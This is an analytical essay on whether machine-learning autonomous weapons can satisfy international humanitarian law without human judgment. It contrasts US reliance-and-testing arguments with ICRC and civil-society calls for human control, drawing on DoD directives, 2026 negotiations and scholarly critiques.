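# Can technical research make machine-learning weapons lawful without human judgment?

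## Learned weapons and the law they must meet

A learned weapon relies on a model trained on data to recognize or select targets. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. A drone that uses a trained model to highlight tanks for a pilot to attack is learned but not autonomous, while a landmine is autonomous but contains no software. The legal controversy is sharpest over weapons that are both learned and autonomous.

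International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war, governs how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. Governments agree that its targeting rules, which are older than machine learning, apply to machine-learning weapons, but they disagree about what compliance requires. Some hold that engineering, testing and legal review are enough. Others, along with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva body that promotes IHL, say the law depends on human judgment that engineering cannot replace.

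The definition of an autonomous weapon is less disputed than it seems. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call the definition given above the "standard" view and find that the US Department of Defense, the ICRC and the campaigning group Human Rights Watch all use it. It covers weapons that armies have owned for decades, such as missiles that home in on radars. Some definitions are narrower. In 2017, for example, the British defense ministry reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons. Almost no system meets that definition, so it doesn't help in deciding how the law should treat weapons that already exist.

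### From training images to a strike

A loitering munition is a small armed aircraft that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive into. To build one that attacks armored vehicles, its makers might collect thousands of pictures of tanks and armored personnel carriers, from many angles and in all weather, along with pictures of trucks, tractors, buses and bare fields. People label each picture. A training program then runs the pictures through a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, and gradually changes those numbers until the outputs mostly agree with the labels. Nobody writes a description of what a tank looks like. The makers freeze the numbers and load the finished model onto the aircraft.

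In flight, a camera feeds images to the model, which gives each object in view a score between 0 and 1. Any object that scores at or above a confidence threshold the designers have chosen, say 0.9, triggers the dive. The model and threshold together determine the munition's target profile, the pattern of sensor readings that triggers a strike. Every autonomous weapon has a target profile, and *Target profiles* (Moyes, 2019) proposed building international rules around the idea because it lets negotiators ask concrete questions about where the boundaries should lie.

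A model's score is the output of a function, and a score of 0.9 means a 90 percent chance that the object is a tank only if someone has checked and adjusted the scores against data. Designers can measure how often the model errs at a given threshold. Suppose they test it on 1,000 pictures of civilian trucks and 1,000 of tanks. At a threshold of 0.9, ten trucks would trigger a strike, and the model would miss 50 tanks. The false-positive rate, the share of protected people or objects that the system wrongly treats as targets, is then 1 percent for trucks. At 0.97, perhaps only two trucks would trigger a strike, but the model would miss 200 tanks. Someone has to choose between these thresholds, and IHL sets no numerical standard for that choice.

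The harm also depends on how many civilian vehicles are in the search area, which the rate doesn't measure. The same model with the same threshold endangers no trucks over an empty steppe, but if 300 civilian trucks and three tanks are moving through the area, a rate of 1 percent puts about as many trucks as tanks over the threshold.

Activation is the moment after which the weapon needs no further human action to select and strike a target. Here the crew launches the aircraft, sets the boundaries of the search area and a time limit, and switches on the attack mode. They may still watch a video link and call off a dive, but the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets American policy on these weapons, counts a weapon as autonomous if it can strike without further input, even if operators can override it. The same aircraft and software can be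 semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on how much the crew chose beforehand. If they have spotted a particular formation of tanks and send the munition after it, the Pentagon treats the weapon as semi-autonomous. If they send it to look for any tank of a given model, it is autonomous, because they have chosen a type of target and not a specific group.

People can inspect a hand-written rule before they use it, whereas with a learned rule they depend mostly on how it has performed so far. The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), a working paper for arms talks in Geneva, describes a missile that detects the emissions of an enemy air-defense system and compares them with an onboard "library" of signatures. If people compiled that library entry by entry, an engineer can read what each entry requires and, after a bad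 strike, look up which one matched. Such a rule can still fail, since a signature can match the wrong emitter. The loitering munition's rule is instead spread across millions of numbers, which may encode things that nobody intended, such as the churned mud around the tanks in the training pictures. Its error rate may also rise in conditions unlike those of its training, a problem known as distribution shift.

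The munition's model stays the same once it is in the field, but weapons that keep learning after activation are a harder case. Lundgren and Wood think these weapons almost certainly cannot undergo the testing required to field them lawfully.

Most of what militaries use today is simpler than either. The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* counts mines, some loitering munitions, close-in guns that shoot down missiles, and active protection systems that guard vehicles against projectiles as autonomous weapons. None of these needs machine learning. Militaries typically use them against missiles, radars or warships, in places without civilians, while an operator watches and can intervene. Mines are the main exception, and the harm they did led most states to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997. Autonomy in weapons is old, but machine learning lets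 a target profile pick out a shape in a photograph as well as a mass of metal or a radar pulse, and makes the profile harder to inspect.

### The rules and whom they bind

Distinction is the rule that attackers may target only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. It also protects fighters who are out of the fight because they are wounded or surrendering. To count as a military objective, an object must both make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and be one whose destruction offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank is a military objective by nature. A civilian truck that an army has borrowed to carry troops becomes one through its use, but only while that use lasts. Armored vehicles are therefore about the easiest targets a learned weapon could have. Even so, recognizing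 a tank on camera is not enough to make an attack lawful. The weapon may still classify a burnt-out wreck as a tank although destroying it gains nothing, and a crew climbing out to surrender is protected.

Proportionality bans attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The munition's score measures only resemblance to an armored vehicle, so it does not reflect how many people are asleep in the house next to the vehicle. Someone has to estimate the expected civilian harm when the weapon is activated. The American paper describes a commander who weighs the risk to civilians from activating the weapon, while the ICRC wants the commander to be sure that every strike the weapon could make within its search area and time limit would be lawful.

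Precautions are the feasible steps that an attacker must take to verify targets and reduce civilian harm. They include choosing a less harmful weapon, warning civilians where circumstances permit, and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military needs. For the munition, precautions might be a shorter time limit or a video link that lets the crew abort. The ICRC argues that the duty to take precautions may oblige a commander to use a different weapon that leaves time for a person to intervene, where that would spare civilians. The United States argues that a reliable autonomous function can itself be a precaution, because it makes strikes more accurate.

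A weapon is indiscriminate if it cannot be directed at a specific military objective, or if its effects cannot be limited as the law requires. The test covers the weapon's normal or expected uses. A weapon that passes can still be used in an indiscriminate attack, because that depends on the circumstances of the particular attack. In the ICRC's example, a commander activates a weapon against troop carriers in an area where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. Using the loitering munition might be lawful over a desert front but unlawful over a market town.

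A legal review is a state's check, before it fields a weapon, that its forces can use the weapon lawfully. The ICRC holds that states must repeat the review whenever a software change affects how the weapon selects or strikes targets, so retraining a weapon's model may require a new review.

These rules bind states through treaties and customary law. The main treaty here is Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions, which binds the states that have joined it. Customary law comes from what states consistently do in the belief that the law requires it, and it binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

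| Rule | Additional Protocol I | Customary rules as the ICRC numbers them |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Articles 48, 51 and 52 | 1 and 7 |
| Ban on indiscriminate attacks | Article 51(4) | 11 to 13 |
| Proportionality | Articles 51(5)(b) and 57 | 14 |
| Precautions | Article 57 | 15 to 21 |
| Ban on indiscriminate weapons | Article 51(4), as a ban on attacks that use them | 71 |
| Legal review | Article 36 | none |

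The United States signed the protocol in 1977 but never ratified it, so it is not a party. It still accepts distinction, proportionality and precautions, and its military's *Law of War Manual* states all three, though the wording sometimes differs. The protocol calls for "all feasible precautions" to avoid or at least minimize civilian harm, while the manual calls for "feasible precautions" to reduce the risk of such harm. The protocol also presumes that a person or object is civilian in case of doubt.

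The larger gap is that Article 36 requires legal reviews only from the protocol's parties, and the United States is not one. It reviews weapons under the Defense Department's own directives, which a later administration could rewrite without breaking any treaty.

### What "without human judgment" can mean

Schmitt and Thurnher, in *Out of the loop*, credit a Human Rights Watch report of November 2012 with starting the debate over whether militaries may lawfully take humans "out of the loop". That phrase is imprecise, and so is "without human judgment", which can stand for three claims with very different defenders.

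Read literally, "without human judgment" means no human judgment at any stage, so nobody chooses the mission, the area, the kind of target or the moment of activation. None of the governments and organizations in this debate defends that. The Pentagon's directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) states that the aim is weapons that carry out what commanders intend, and the 2019 paper places the law's duties on combatants, not machines. Human Rights Watch (2023) agrees that human judgment is essential to compliance but complains that the new directive kept the old one's ambiguities.

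"Without human judgment" can also mean that nobody judges each strike after the weapon is activated. The United States does defend this for some weapons in some circumstances. Its examples are an active protection system that fires at incoming projectiles its crew didn't know about, and a field of anti-tank mines laid across a mountain pass. It requires that the weapon perform reliably, that the risk to civilians not be excessive, and that commanders take any other feasible precautions.

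The ICRC does not reject the practice outright either. It wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military objectives by nature, away from civilians, under human supervision and within limits of time, area and scale. The loitering munition over an empty desert might meet those terms if its users could explain well enough what would set it off, which is difficult with a trained model.

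Finally, the phrase can mean no human judgment beyond what existing law already requires, which is also an American position. The United States' *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) calls the law of war a "robust and appropriate framework" for regulating all weapons. But the claim has little content until someone establishes what existing law requires. The ICRC reads the same rules as already requiring human judgment specific to the context of an attack, so it could accept the American statement and still reject nearly all the conclusions the United States draws from it.

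The question for technical research is whether good engineering can make it lawful to leave each strike to a trained model once people have judged the mission and switched the weapon on.

The United States and like-minded states say that technical research can make learned weapons lawful without human judgment under existing law, if testing and legal review are rigorous. The ICRC, many scholars and civil-society groups hold that only human judgment and control can satisfy the law, and Human Rights Watch (2019) called for a binding treaty to secure it. Others take a middle position and would allow learned weapons only against narrow classes of target in controlled settings. The ICRC's treaty proposal goes part of the way toward that position. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count of pro-treaty governments midway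 through a November 2026 conference in Geneva. The conference ended without a commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Treaties on mines cover one old kind of autonomous weapon, but as of December 2026 no treaty specifically covers autonomous weapons as a class.

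## The case that engineering, testing and legal review are enough

The American argument begins with a premise from the United States' 2019 working paper, that legal duties fall on combatants and not on machines. Only the people who use a weapon can therefore obey or break the law, and what matters is whether they act reasonably in relying on it, so nobody has to prove that a trained model understands what a civilian is. A commander may rely on an autonomous function to the degree that it performs accurately and consistently, which engineers can improve and testers can measure.

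Two further premises support this. The targeting rules govern "attacks", and on the American reading, switching on a weapon may be only part of an attack, or not an attack at all. Militaries also carry out their duties through a chain of command, so one officer may decide whether a precaution is feasible while another unit warns civilians. If both premises hold, no single person has to make every legal judgment at the moment of a strike.

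All combatants must still show "due regard" for civilians when they attack. The United States would measure this by the general practice of states and the common standards of the military profession. This is a weakness because armies would then set the standard by which others judge them. If most armies came to leave strikes to trained models, what counts as due regard would presumably change too.

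### What testing must show in the three scenarios

The United States thinks the law's demands depend on what a commander uses autonomy for, and it describes three scenarios.

The easiest case is striking a target that a person has already chosen. An operator identifies an air-defense system and fires a missile, which recognizes the target's emissions and steers toward them. The United States treats this almost the same as firing a missile without that function, since the operator made the same choice in both cases. Testing has to show that the function makes the missile more accurate. If it instead sent the missile at civilian objects at random, the weapon would be inherently indiscriminate and every use of it unlawful. Many seekers trained by machine learning would fall between these two cases. One might hit the chosen radar far more often than an older missile would, but occasionally swerve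 toward a weather station that the older missile would never have struck. The American example of clearly lawful reliance is a function that only improves accuracy, so it gives little guidance on a function that also introduces a new kind of error.

Autonomy can also inform a decision that a person makes. Counter-battery radar, for instance, traces incoming rockets back to their launch point so that artillery can return fire. For such uses, testing must show how often the machine mistakes civilian objects for military objectives. The United States also considers whether the operator properly weighs the machine's assessment against other evidence, and how urgent the decision is.

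The United States gives two examples. Relying on the machine seems reasonable if its false-positive rate is very low, even compared with a person's, intelligence reports point to the same threat, and combat is under way. It seems unreasonable if the rate is significant, the context contradicts the machine's output, and there is time to check again. The United States doesn't rank these factors, so its test doesn't settle whether a commander under fire can reasonably rely on an accurate model that has flagged a vehicle that doesn't fit the intelligence.

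Corroborating context matters because a commander can't tell from a model's false-positive rate alone how far to trust an alert. In the earlier example of 300 trucks and three tanks, any given alert is right only about half the time. If scouts report 30 tanks moving among 30 trucks, the same model, with the same false-positive rate, will flag 28 or 29 tanks and probably no trucks, so an alert is right about 99 percent of the time.

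Someone also has to test people and the model on the same scenes, under the same time pressure, before anyone can say which makes fewer errors.

Israel's use of its Lavender system in Gaza suggests what failing the test might look like. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), a commentary on a blog of the US military academy at West Point, Lavender generated tens of thousands of potential human targets, and operators often spent about twenty seconds on each. The reported error rate was 10 percent, and strikes often hit people in their family homes. Relying on a system that makes so many errors, with so little time for corroboration and no obvious need to decide within seconds, looks unreasonable by the American standard, though that standard works only if commanders apply it when they are busy.

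The hardest scenario is when the weapon strikes targets that nobody knew of at activation, as when an active protection system fires at incoming projectiles. In the American view, for which the anti-tank mine is the precedent, a commander can respect distinction by intending to attack whatever military objectives appear, provided the weapon is reliable enough for force to go where the commander intends. Testing therefore has to cover everything the weapon might plausibly meet in its area during its time limit, since no operator will weigh context before each strike.

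An alternative is to confine the weapon to an area that is entirely a military objective, such as an enemy headquarters complex, so the software has much less to do. The United States noted in 2018 that this resembles artillery fire on the area. Testing then mainly has to show that the weapon stays inside the boundaries.

For proportionality, the United States' *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) lists what a commander should consider before switching on such a weapon: how many civilians will be in the area while it operates, how well it picks out military objectives, what risk a correct strike poses to people nearby, how many military objectives are likely to be there, and how well any precautions work. A rough sum shows how these fit together:

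expected civilian harm ≈ (civilian vehicles × false-positive rate × harm per mistaken strike) + (military targets struck × harm to bystanders per correct strike)

Precautions can reduce any of these numbers. A shorter time limit, for instance, means fewer civilian vehicles enter the area. If a commander launches enough munitions to hit everything the model flags among those 300 trucks, the first part of the sum is about three destroyed trucks and whoever is inside them, not counting bystanders.

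The United States lets commanders count more than destroyed targets when they weigh a weapon's military advantage. A weapon may bring an advantage by protecting the forces operating it, tying up enemy resources or steering enemy movements, perhaps without firing.

The 2020 commentaries also hold that unintended harm from accidents or malfunctions is not as such a violation of IHL. This principle is familiar for a missile whose fin jams, but it is harder to accept for a machine-learning weapon with a measured error rate, because the commander expects some mistaken strikes, even without knowing which trucks they will hit. The American framework includes those expected mistakes in the proportionality calculation, along with expected harm to bystanders near a genuine target. Whether the law allows this is disputed, and better testing can't settle the question but only makes the expected mistakes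 harder to call accidents.

The United States also warns against moving a weapon from one use to another. A missile designed and tested to home in on a target chosen by an operator may cause unanticipated problems if a unit sends it to find targets by itself. This is a serious concern for a trained model, because the operator's choice of target had kept it from encountering most of the scenes that could confuse it.

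### What the Pentagon requires before fielding

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", sets out this approach as a procedure. Developers must verify and validate hardware and software, which roughly means checking that the weapon meets its design requirements and suits its purpose. They must then test it in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts, and look for unexpected behavior. The weapon must complete engagements within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or request more operator input.

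Some requirements are specific to AI. Testers must confirm that the AI is as robust as its design requires and that engineers can quickly reprogram it on new data. After fielding the weapon, the military must keep collecting data, retest it when its software changes, and watch for changes in the environment that require new tests. This is a sensible response to distribution shift, but it depends on having enough testers and on someone noticing the shift before the weapon makes a serious mistake.

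The directive contains no minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but it makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on them. It defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended strikes to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, and adds that this does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets.

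Senior officials must also approve most new autonomous weapons twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff check the design, the test plans and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering, and the group checks what testing has demonstrated. Lawyers must have completed a full legal review by then.

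The exceptions are considerable:

- Semi-autonomous weapons skip the senior review, as do operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed platforms or drones against objects such as missiles.
- Weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects also skip it.
- The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.
- The directive does not cover mines at all.

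A loitering munition that searches for any tank of a given model would need both approvals. A munition with an identical trained model would need neither if its makers intended it only to strike a formation that an operator has selected, though it would still have to pass testing and legal review. A later version needs new senior approval if its algorithms, targets, environment or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved, so someone must also decide when retraining counts as a substantial change.

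Legal review checks whether the engineered weapon can be used lawfully. The United States does not accept that customary law requires these reviews, but it calls them good practice and recommends that lawyers take part throughout development. Reviewers ask whether the weapon is inherently indiscriminate and whether forces can lawfully use it as intended. They should also advise on reducing civilian harm. To answer those questions, they need to understand the weapon's likely effects in different settings. Realistic tests are supposed to provide that understanding, so a legal opinion based on poor tests has little evidence behind it.

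The United States treats the opacity of trained models as a defect for researchers to reduce, not a reason to exclude a whole class of weapons. In 2018 it acknowledged that current AI often works in ways its operators cannot see, and it pointed to a Pentagon research program on systems that can explain their rationale and convey how they will behave. The 2023 directive calls for technologies that relevant personnel can audit and explain.

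### The revision of 2026

These requirements may soon change. On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline was in early September. The Pentagon had not published a new version by late September, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that cites The Washington Post.

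The memorandum orders agencies to speed up adoption and remove unnecessary barriers, but it also requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. Applied strictly, that is a demanding standard for a trained model. The memorandum also calls for standard testing methods and an AI test range. It refers to AI that respects the chain of command, but does not use the phrase "human judgment".

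In February and March the Pentagon pressed the AI company Anthropic to drop contract terms that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the department had by then received an order to make vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. If lawfulness is the only limit, whether a model can be used in such a weapon depends on what the law requires and who checks compliance.

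Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the department was balancing rapid adoption against the risk that enemies might manipulate such weapons into harming friendly troops or civilians. Congress should at least learn of any change, because the law requires the secretary to notify the defense committees within 30 days and explain the reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

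A revision could also widen the rules. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software that combines sensor feeds and selects targets as a weapon system. The 2023 directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so a stand-alone program that recommends targets probably falls outside its testing rules. Yet under the American reliance test, a commander needs to know how often such a program errs. The CSIS proposal would help to bring these programs under the testing rules, which could supply that error rate.

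### The humanitarian argument

The United States considers autonomy permissible, and also argues that it can protect civilians and that refusing it may lead to more deaths. A US working paper of March 2018, *Humanitarian Benefits of Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes munitions that disable themselves if they miss, software that alerts commanders to civilians nearby, and better estimates of a strike's effects. Machines may also reduce the need to shoot immediately in self-defense, since a robot under fire can wait when a frightened soldier might not.

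The United States builds a legal point on this. Suppose that an army wants to stop enemy forces from crossing an area. A weapon that attacks only those forces might harm fewer civilians than a marked minefield or an artillery barrage, both of which can be lawful. Using the autonomous weapon might then count as a precaution that the army should take. Autonomy could also help after a strike. Automatic logs would give investigators a record, software could flag unusual uses for review, and an update could correct a fault across a whole fleet. (The same update could of course spread a new fault just as quickly.)

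The American papers describe what such systems could do, but they include no measurements of civilian harm with and without a learned weapon. Their best evidence is the set of existing systems that the United States cited in 2018. These included shipboard guns and missile defenses that hit incoming projectiles faster and more accurately than a gunner could, and an Air Force system that takes over an aircraft about to fly into the ground. These examples show that taking control away from a person can serve that person's intentions. But they involve easier problems than telling military targets from civilians, because the ground doesn't disguise itself and what appears to be a missile closing on a ship is rarely a civilian object.

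Still, anyone who wants a human decision before every strike needs to answer this argument. If a tested weapon did kill fewer civilians than the soldiers it replaced, an army that left it in storage would have to justify that choice.

### "Good faith human judgement and care"

In 2023 the United States and six allies (Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom) put this position into treaty-like language in the *Draft Articles on Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The draft would prohibit weapons that nobody can use in accordance with IHL, including inherently indiscriminate ones, and would bar states from designing autonomous weapons to attack civilians. For other autonomous weapons, it sets out how distinction, proportionality and precautions apply, but does not require a person to approve each strike.

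By the Geneva talks of March 2026, more than 70 states supported a binding standard of human control, or of "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The Lieber Institute reports that the American delegation refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". This wording is close to that of older American documents. The 2019 paper calls for commanders to assess the information they have in good faith, and the directive calls for them to use weapons with appropriate care. A standard of good faith and care focuses on whether the decision-maker was honest and diligent, rather than on how much that person could see or stop once the weapon was running.

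The United States reasonably objects to the word "control". It observed in 2018 that an operator may control every function of a weapon and still press "approve" by reflex, exercising little judgment. Automation might even improve judgment by freeing the operator to study the wider situation. But good faith doesn't guarantee sound judgment either, because a commander can sincerely trust a model whose weaknesses nobody has explained.

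American diplomacy later in 2026 fits awkwardly with the engineering case. On the last day of the September talks, American and Russian diplomats had several safeguards cut from the text, according to the Washington Post account that Tan relays. These included requirements that weapons operate predictably and reliably, and that people review targets identified by AI before a strike. Opposing human review is consistent with the American position, but opposing the reliability requirement is odd, since a weapon's reliability entitles a commander to depend on it. The most likely explanation is the longstanding American view that technology changes too quickly for international standards to keep up. Even so, the cut leaves each government to ensure that its own weapons are reliable.

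### Where the judgment goes

Some of the best-known scholarly defenses are older than these negotiations. Schmitt and Thurnher argued in 2013 that critics were confusing weapons that are unlawful in themselves with unlawful uses of lawful weapons. In their view, even a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians may be lawful in a remote desert or far out at sea. They also argued that humans remain part of the decision when nobody supervises the strike, because people program the weapon, set its limits and decide to launch it.

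Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors, made a more political case in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013). They expected autonomy to arrive in small steps, as weapons got faster and operators had less to do, which would make it unclear where a ban should draw the line. They also thought a ban might deprive armies of weapons that spare civilians. They wanted the United States and its partners to develop common standards through weapons reviews and national policy. Those reviews now have to do more than in 2013, because a reviewer may have to assess a target profile that no person wrote.

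Together, these arguments keep human judgment but move it earlier. Engineers and officials judge which objects the model should recognize and how many errors are acceptable. Lawyers judge the intended uses. The commander judges whether the weapon suits the time and place of the attack. Once activated, the weapon carries out their decisions, perhaps with an operator watching. The scheme works only if those earlier judgments are still sound when the weapon strikes, which is why testing and limits on time and area matter so much to the American case.

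None of this requires a machine that can apply the law, though some researchers hope to build one. The roboticist Ronald Arkin designed an "ethical governor", software meant to block unlawful strikes. The United States holds that nobody has to program the machine to assess whether a target is a military objective. Designers can instead pick a signature that civilian objects generally lack, such as the emissions of an enemy radar, and leave the legal judgment to the people who choose the signature and where to use the weapon.

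The more modest argument is easier to defend, but it depends on finding a sensor pattern that matches legal status. This is often possible for radars and tanks. But a civilian truck that an army has borrowed to carry troops may look just like any other civilian truck, so either a person has to judge its status or the machine has to try. Schmitt and Thurnher came close to the second option when they suggested that software might in principle weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, within values that people set beforehand. The argument in the American papers does not depend on that claim for a missile defense system, but it would depend on something like it for a weapon that searches on its own among civilians for targets whose status depends on their use.

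## The case that only human control can satisfy the law

The ICRC agrees with the United States that the law's duties fall on people, not machines, but it does not accept that having good reason to rely on a machine is enough to meet those duties. It holds that people must make the judgments the law requires themselves, and that a weapon that prevents them from doing so is unlawful. It makes this argument most fully in a position paper published in October 2025 and reissued with edits that December.

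### The argument from blind firing

The argument has five steps:

1. After activation, an autonomous weapon strikes whatever its sensors match to its target profile. The user does not choose the particular person or object, and probably will not know which one it will be, or exactly when and where the strike will happen.
2. Distinction, proportionality and precautions call for human assessments that are specific to the context of an attack. People cannot hand these assessments over to a machine.
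3. Since nobody has to intervene after activation, users must make the assessments beforehand, for every strike the weapon could carry out within its area and time limit.
4. Users who cannot understand, predict or explain what the weapon will do cannot make those assessments. They are in effect firing blind.
5. Since users who fire blind cannot direct a weapon or limit its effects, a weapon whose design forces them to do so is indiscriminate by nature and unlawful everywhere.

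The first three steps apply to every autonomous weapon, including a radar-seeking missile whose signature library an engineer can read. They restrict how commanders may use these weapons but don't outlaw any. The ban comes from the last two steps, which concern only weapons whose behavior users cannot foresee. If a weapon is unpredictable only because of the setting, the ICRC objects to the attack, not the weapon.

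The third step depends on what counts as an attack. The ICRC holds that each strike on a target the weapon selects is an attack that began when the weapon was activated. The United States says activation may not be an attack. The ICRC argues partly that humans must make the legal assessments and can only make them before activation, but this assumes much of what the United States disputes. The ICRC's stronger reason is that a treaty on landmines already applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment soldiers lay the mines.

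The two readings give different results in the earlier example of 300 civilian trucks and three tanks. Under the American approach, a commander could weigh the expected harm from all the strikes together against the advantage of stopping the tanks. The ICRC would let the commander assess several strikes together only if they formed one concerted attack, as when loitering munitions target the radars of a single air-defense system. Otherwise each strike needs its own justification, and destroying a civilian truck brings no military advantage. The ICRC would object even before assessing proportionality, because activating the weapon among so many civilian trucks would be an indiscriminate attack.

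The ICRC also doubts that people can make all the necessary judgments in advance. The duty to call off an unlawful attack lasts until the strike, so neither orders given beforehand nor a technical feature such as a deactivation timer is a sufficient precaution on its own.

### What users must be able to foresee

The ICRC compares what users must know about an autonomous weapon to what an attacker must know about a guided bomb. Smoke can defeat laser guidance and false signals can defeat GPS, so an attacker needs to know which of them the bomb uses. Users of an autonomous weapon must know how its sensors work, what its target profile is, how darkness, weather and enemy deception affect it, and what errors it might make. None of this requires a commander to read the millions of numbers in a neural network.

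For the loitering munition, that includes knowing what besides a tank could set it off. The ICRC says that activating a weapon without this knowledge is an indiscriminate attack. This requirement is especially hard to meet with a learned weapon, because testers can measure how often the model errs on buses and tractors, but no one has a list of everything it might mistake for a tank.

The ICRC's wording varies in strictness. In some places it says that users are firing blind if they cannot understand, predict *or* explain the weapon's output. Elsewhere it says that they need only understand, predict and explain its effects "sufficiently", and foresee them with a reasonable degree of certainty. Suppose a crew knows from thousands of trials that the model does not target buses, but cannot say why. The crew does not seem to be firing blind while it fights in conditions like those of the trials.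 The description fits better if all the trials were in summer and the crew is fighting in snow, because without an explanation nobody can tell which results still hold.

Lawyers reviewing a weapon have the same difficulty as crews in predicting how it will behave. War makes prediction even harder because enemies hack and deceive weapons, and autonomous systems from opposing sides may interact in ways that neither side foresaw. The ICRC concludes that these weapons are inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime.

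The ICRC goes further on two kinds of system: weapons that keep learning after activation, and complex swarms, groups of weapons that coordinate with each other and may behave in ways nobody designed. Users can know only the probabilities of what such a system will do, and those depend on the conditions they expect it to meet. The ICRC finds it hard to accept that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects, and concludes that such weapons would likely be indiscriminate by nature. But artillery shells also scatter according to probabilities, so the ICRC needs a further reason why a commander can't rely on probabilities here.

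It is unclear whether this covers a weapon with a frozen model. Much of the reasoning concerns weapons whose functioning changes during an attack. But the ICRC's list of weapons likely to have unpredictable effects includes those that "incorporate machine learning", with no exception for models that have stopped learning. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, an advocacy paper of June 2026, singles out "non-deterministic AI" as a source of unpredictability. A frozen image classifier is normally deterministic, since the same picture always gets the same score. The loitering munition is hard to predict because its classifier will have to score pictures nobody has tested.

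### What machines fail to perceive

Other critics had argued for years that machines are not competent to apply the law. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) argued that even weapons with special compliance software would not meet the law's requirements. To tell a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter, a soldier has to understand the intentions behind a person's actions, which the organization said a robot could not do. Intention can determine whether a person is a lawful target, even when a camera might record the same movements either way. In an example from the ICRC, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base for personal gain remains protected, but one who steals them to help the enemy is a lawful target while doing so.

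Noel Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, identified three deficiencies in robots. Their sensors could detect that something was human, but not much else. Programmers had no definition of a civilian that they could code, because Additional Protocol I defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant. Robots also lacked common sense and awareness of what was happening around them. Sharkey's example is the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that compares radar signals with a database and dives on the source of any that are not friendly. It cannot distinguish a radar at an anti-aircraft station from one on the roof of a school.

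Machine learning has weakened the first two points. Sharkey thought even limited visual discrimination in narrow circumstances might take up to fifty years, but image recognition has improved much faster. A trained model also needs no written definition, because it learns from labeled examples. But somebody has to supply the labels. A person can label a tank from a picture, but may not be able to tell whether a man loading a truck is supplying troops or fleeing with his belongings. If a person's legal status depends on facts outside the picture, more pictures of the same kind won't help, though other sources of information might.

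Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) argued that nobody could program a machine in advance for the infinite number of situations it might face. That objection concerned written rules. A trained model responds to scenes that nobody listed, so the question now is how often it responds correctly. Better technology could in principle answer these objections. Sharkey suspected that human-level discrimination might be computationally intractable, but allowed that an unforeseen breakthrough could overturn this view.

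Sharkey divides proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is choosing and aiming a munition to do the least harm, and the US military already had software for this, called "bugsplat". If a target stood near a school with 200 children, such software might find a bomb that would kill only fifty of them. Even a perfect forecast of those deaths would not settle the hard problem, which is whether to strike at all. Sharkey considers this a qualitative and subjective decision that belongs to accountable commanders.

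Sharkey also objected to how some roboticists described their software. Ronald Arkin, who designed the "ethical governor", included a variable called guilt, which rose with each ethical violation and disabled the weapon once it passed a threshold. Sharkey compared it to a thermostat that cuts off the heat. This is a good reply to anyone who claims that robots will be more humane than soldiers, but it is weaker against the American argument, which depends only on the machine being accurate.

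### Duties that only people can hold

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, argued in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012) that no level of performance would justify letting a machine make targeting decisions.

Asaro reads the law as giving combatants a duty to consider the lives and property that an action may destroy, rather than a calculation to get right. A machine that always reached the same answer as a conscientious soldier would still not have performed that duty. Asaro also argues that a commander cannot delegate the duty to a machine. Military authority passes down a chain of responsible people, who must supervise the subordinates they delegate to, and a machine is not a responsible agent. Asaro concludes that a person must make an informed decision in every use of lethal force.

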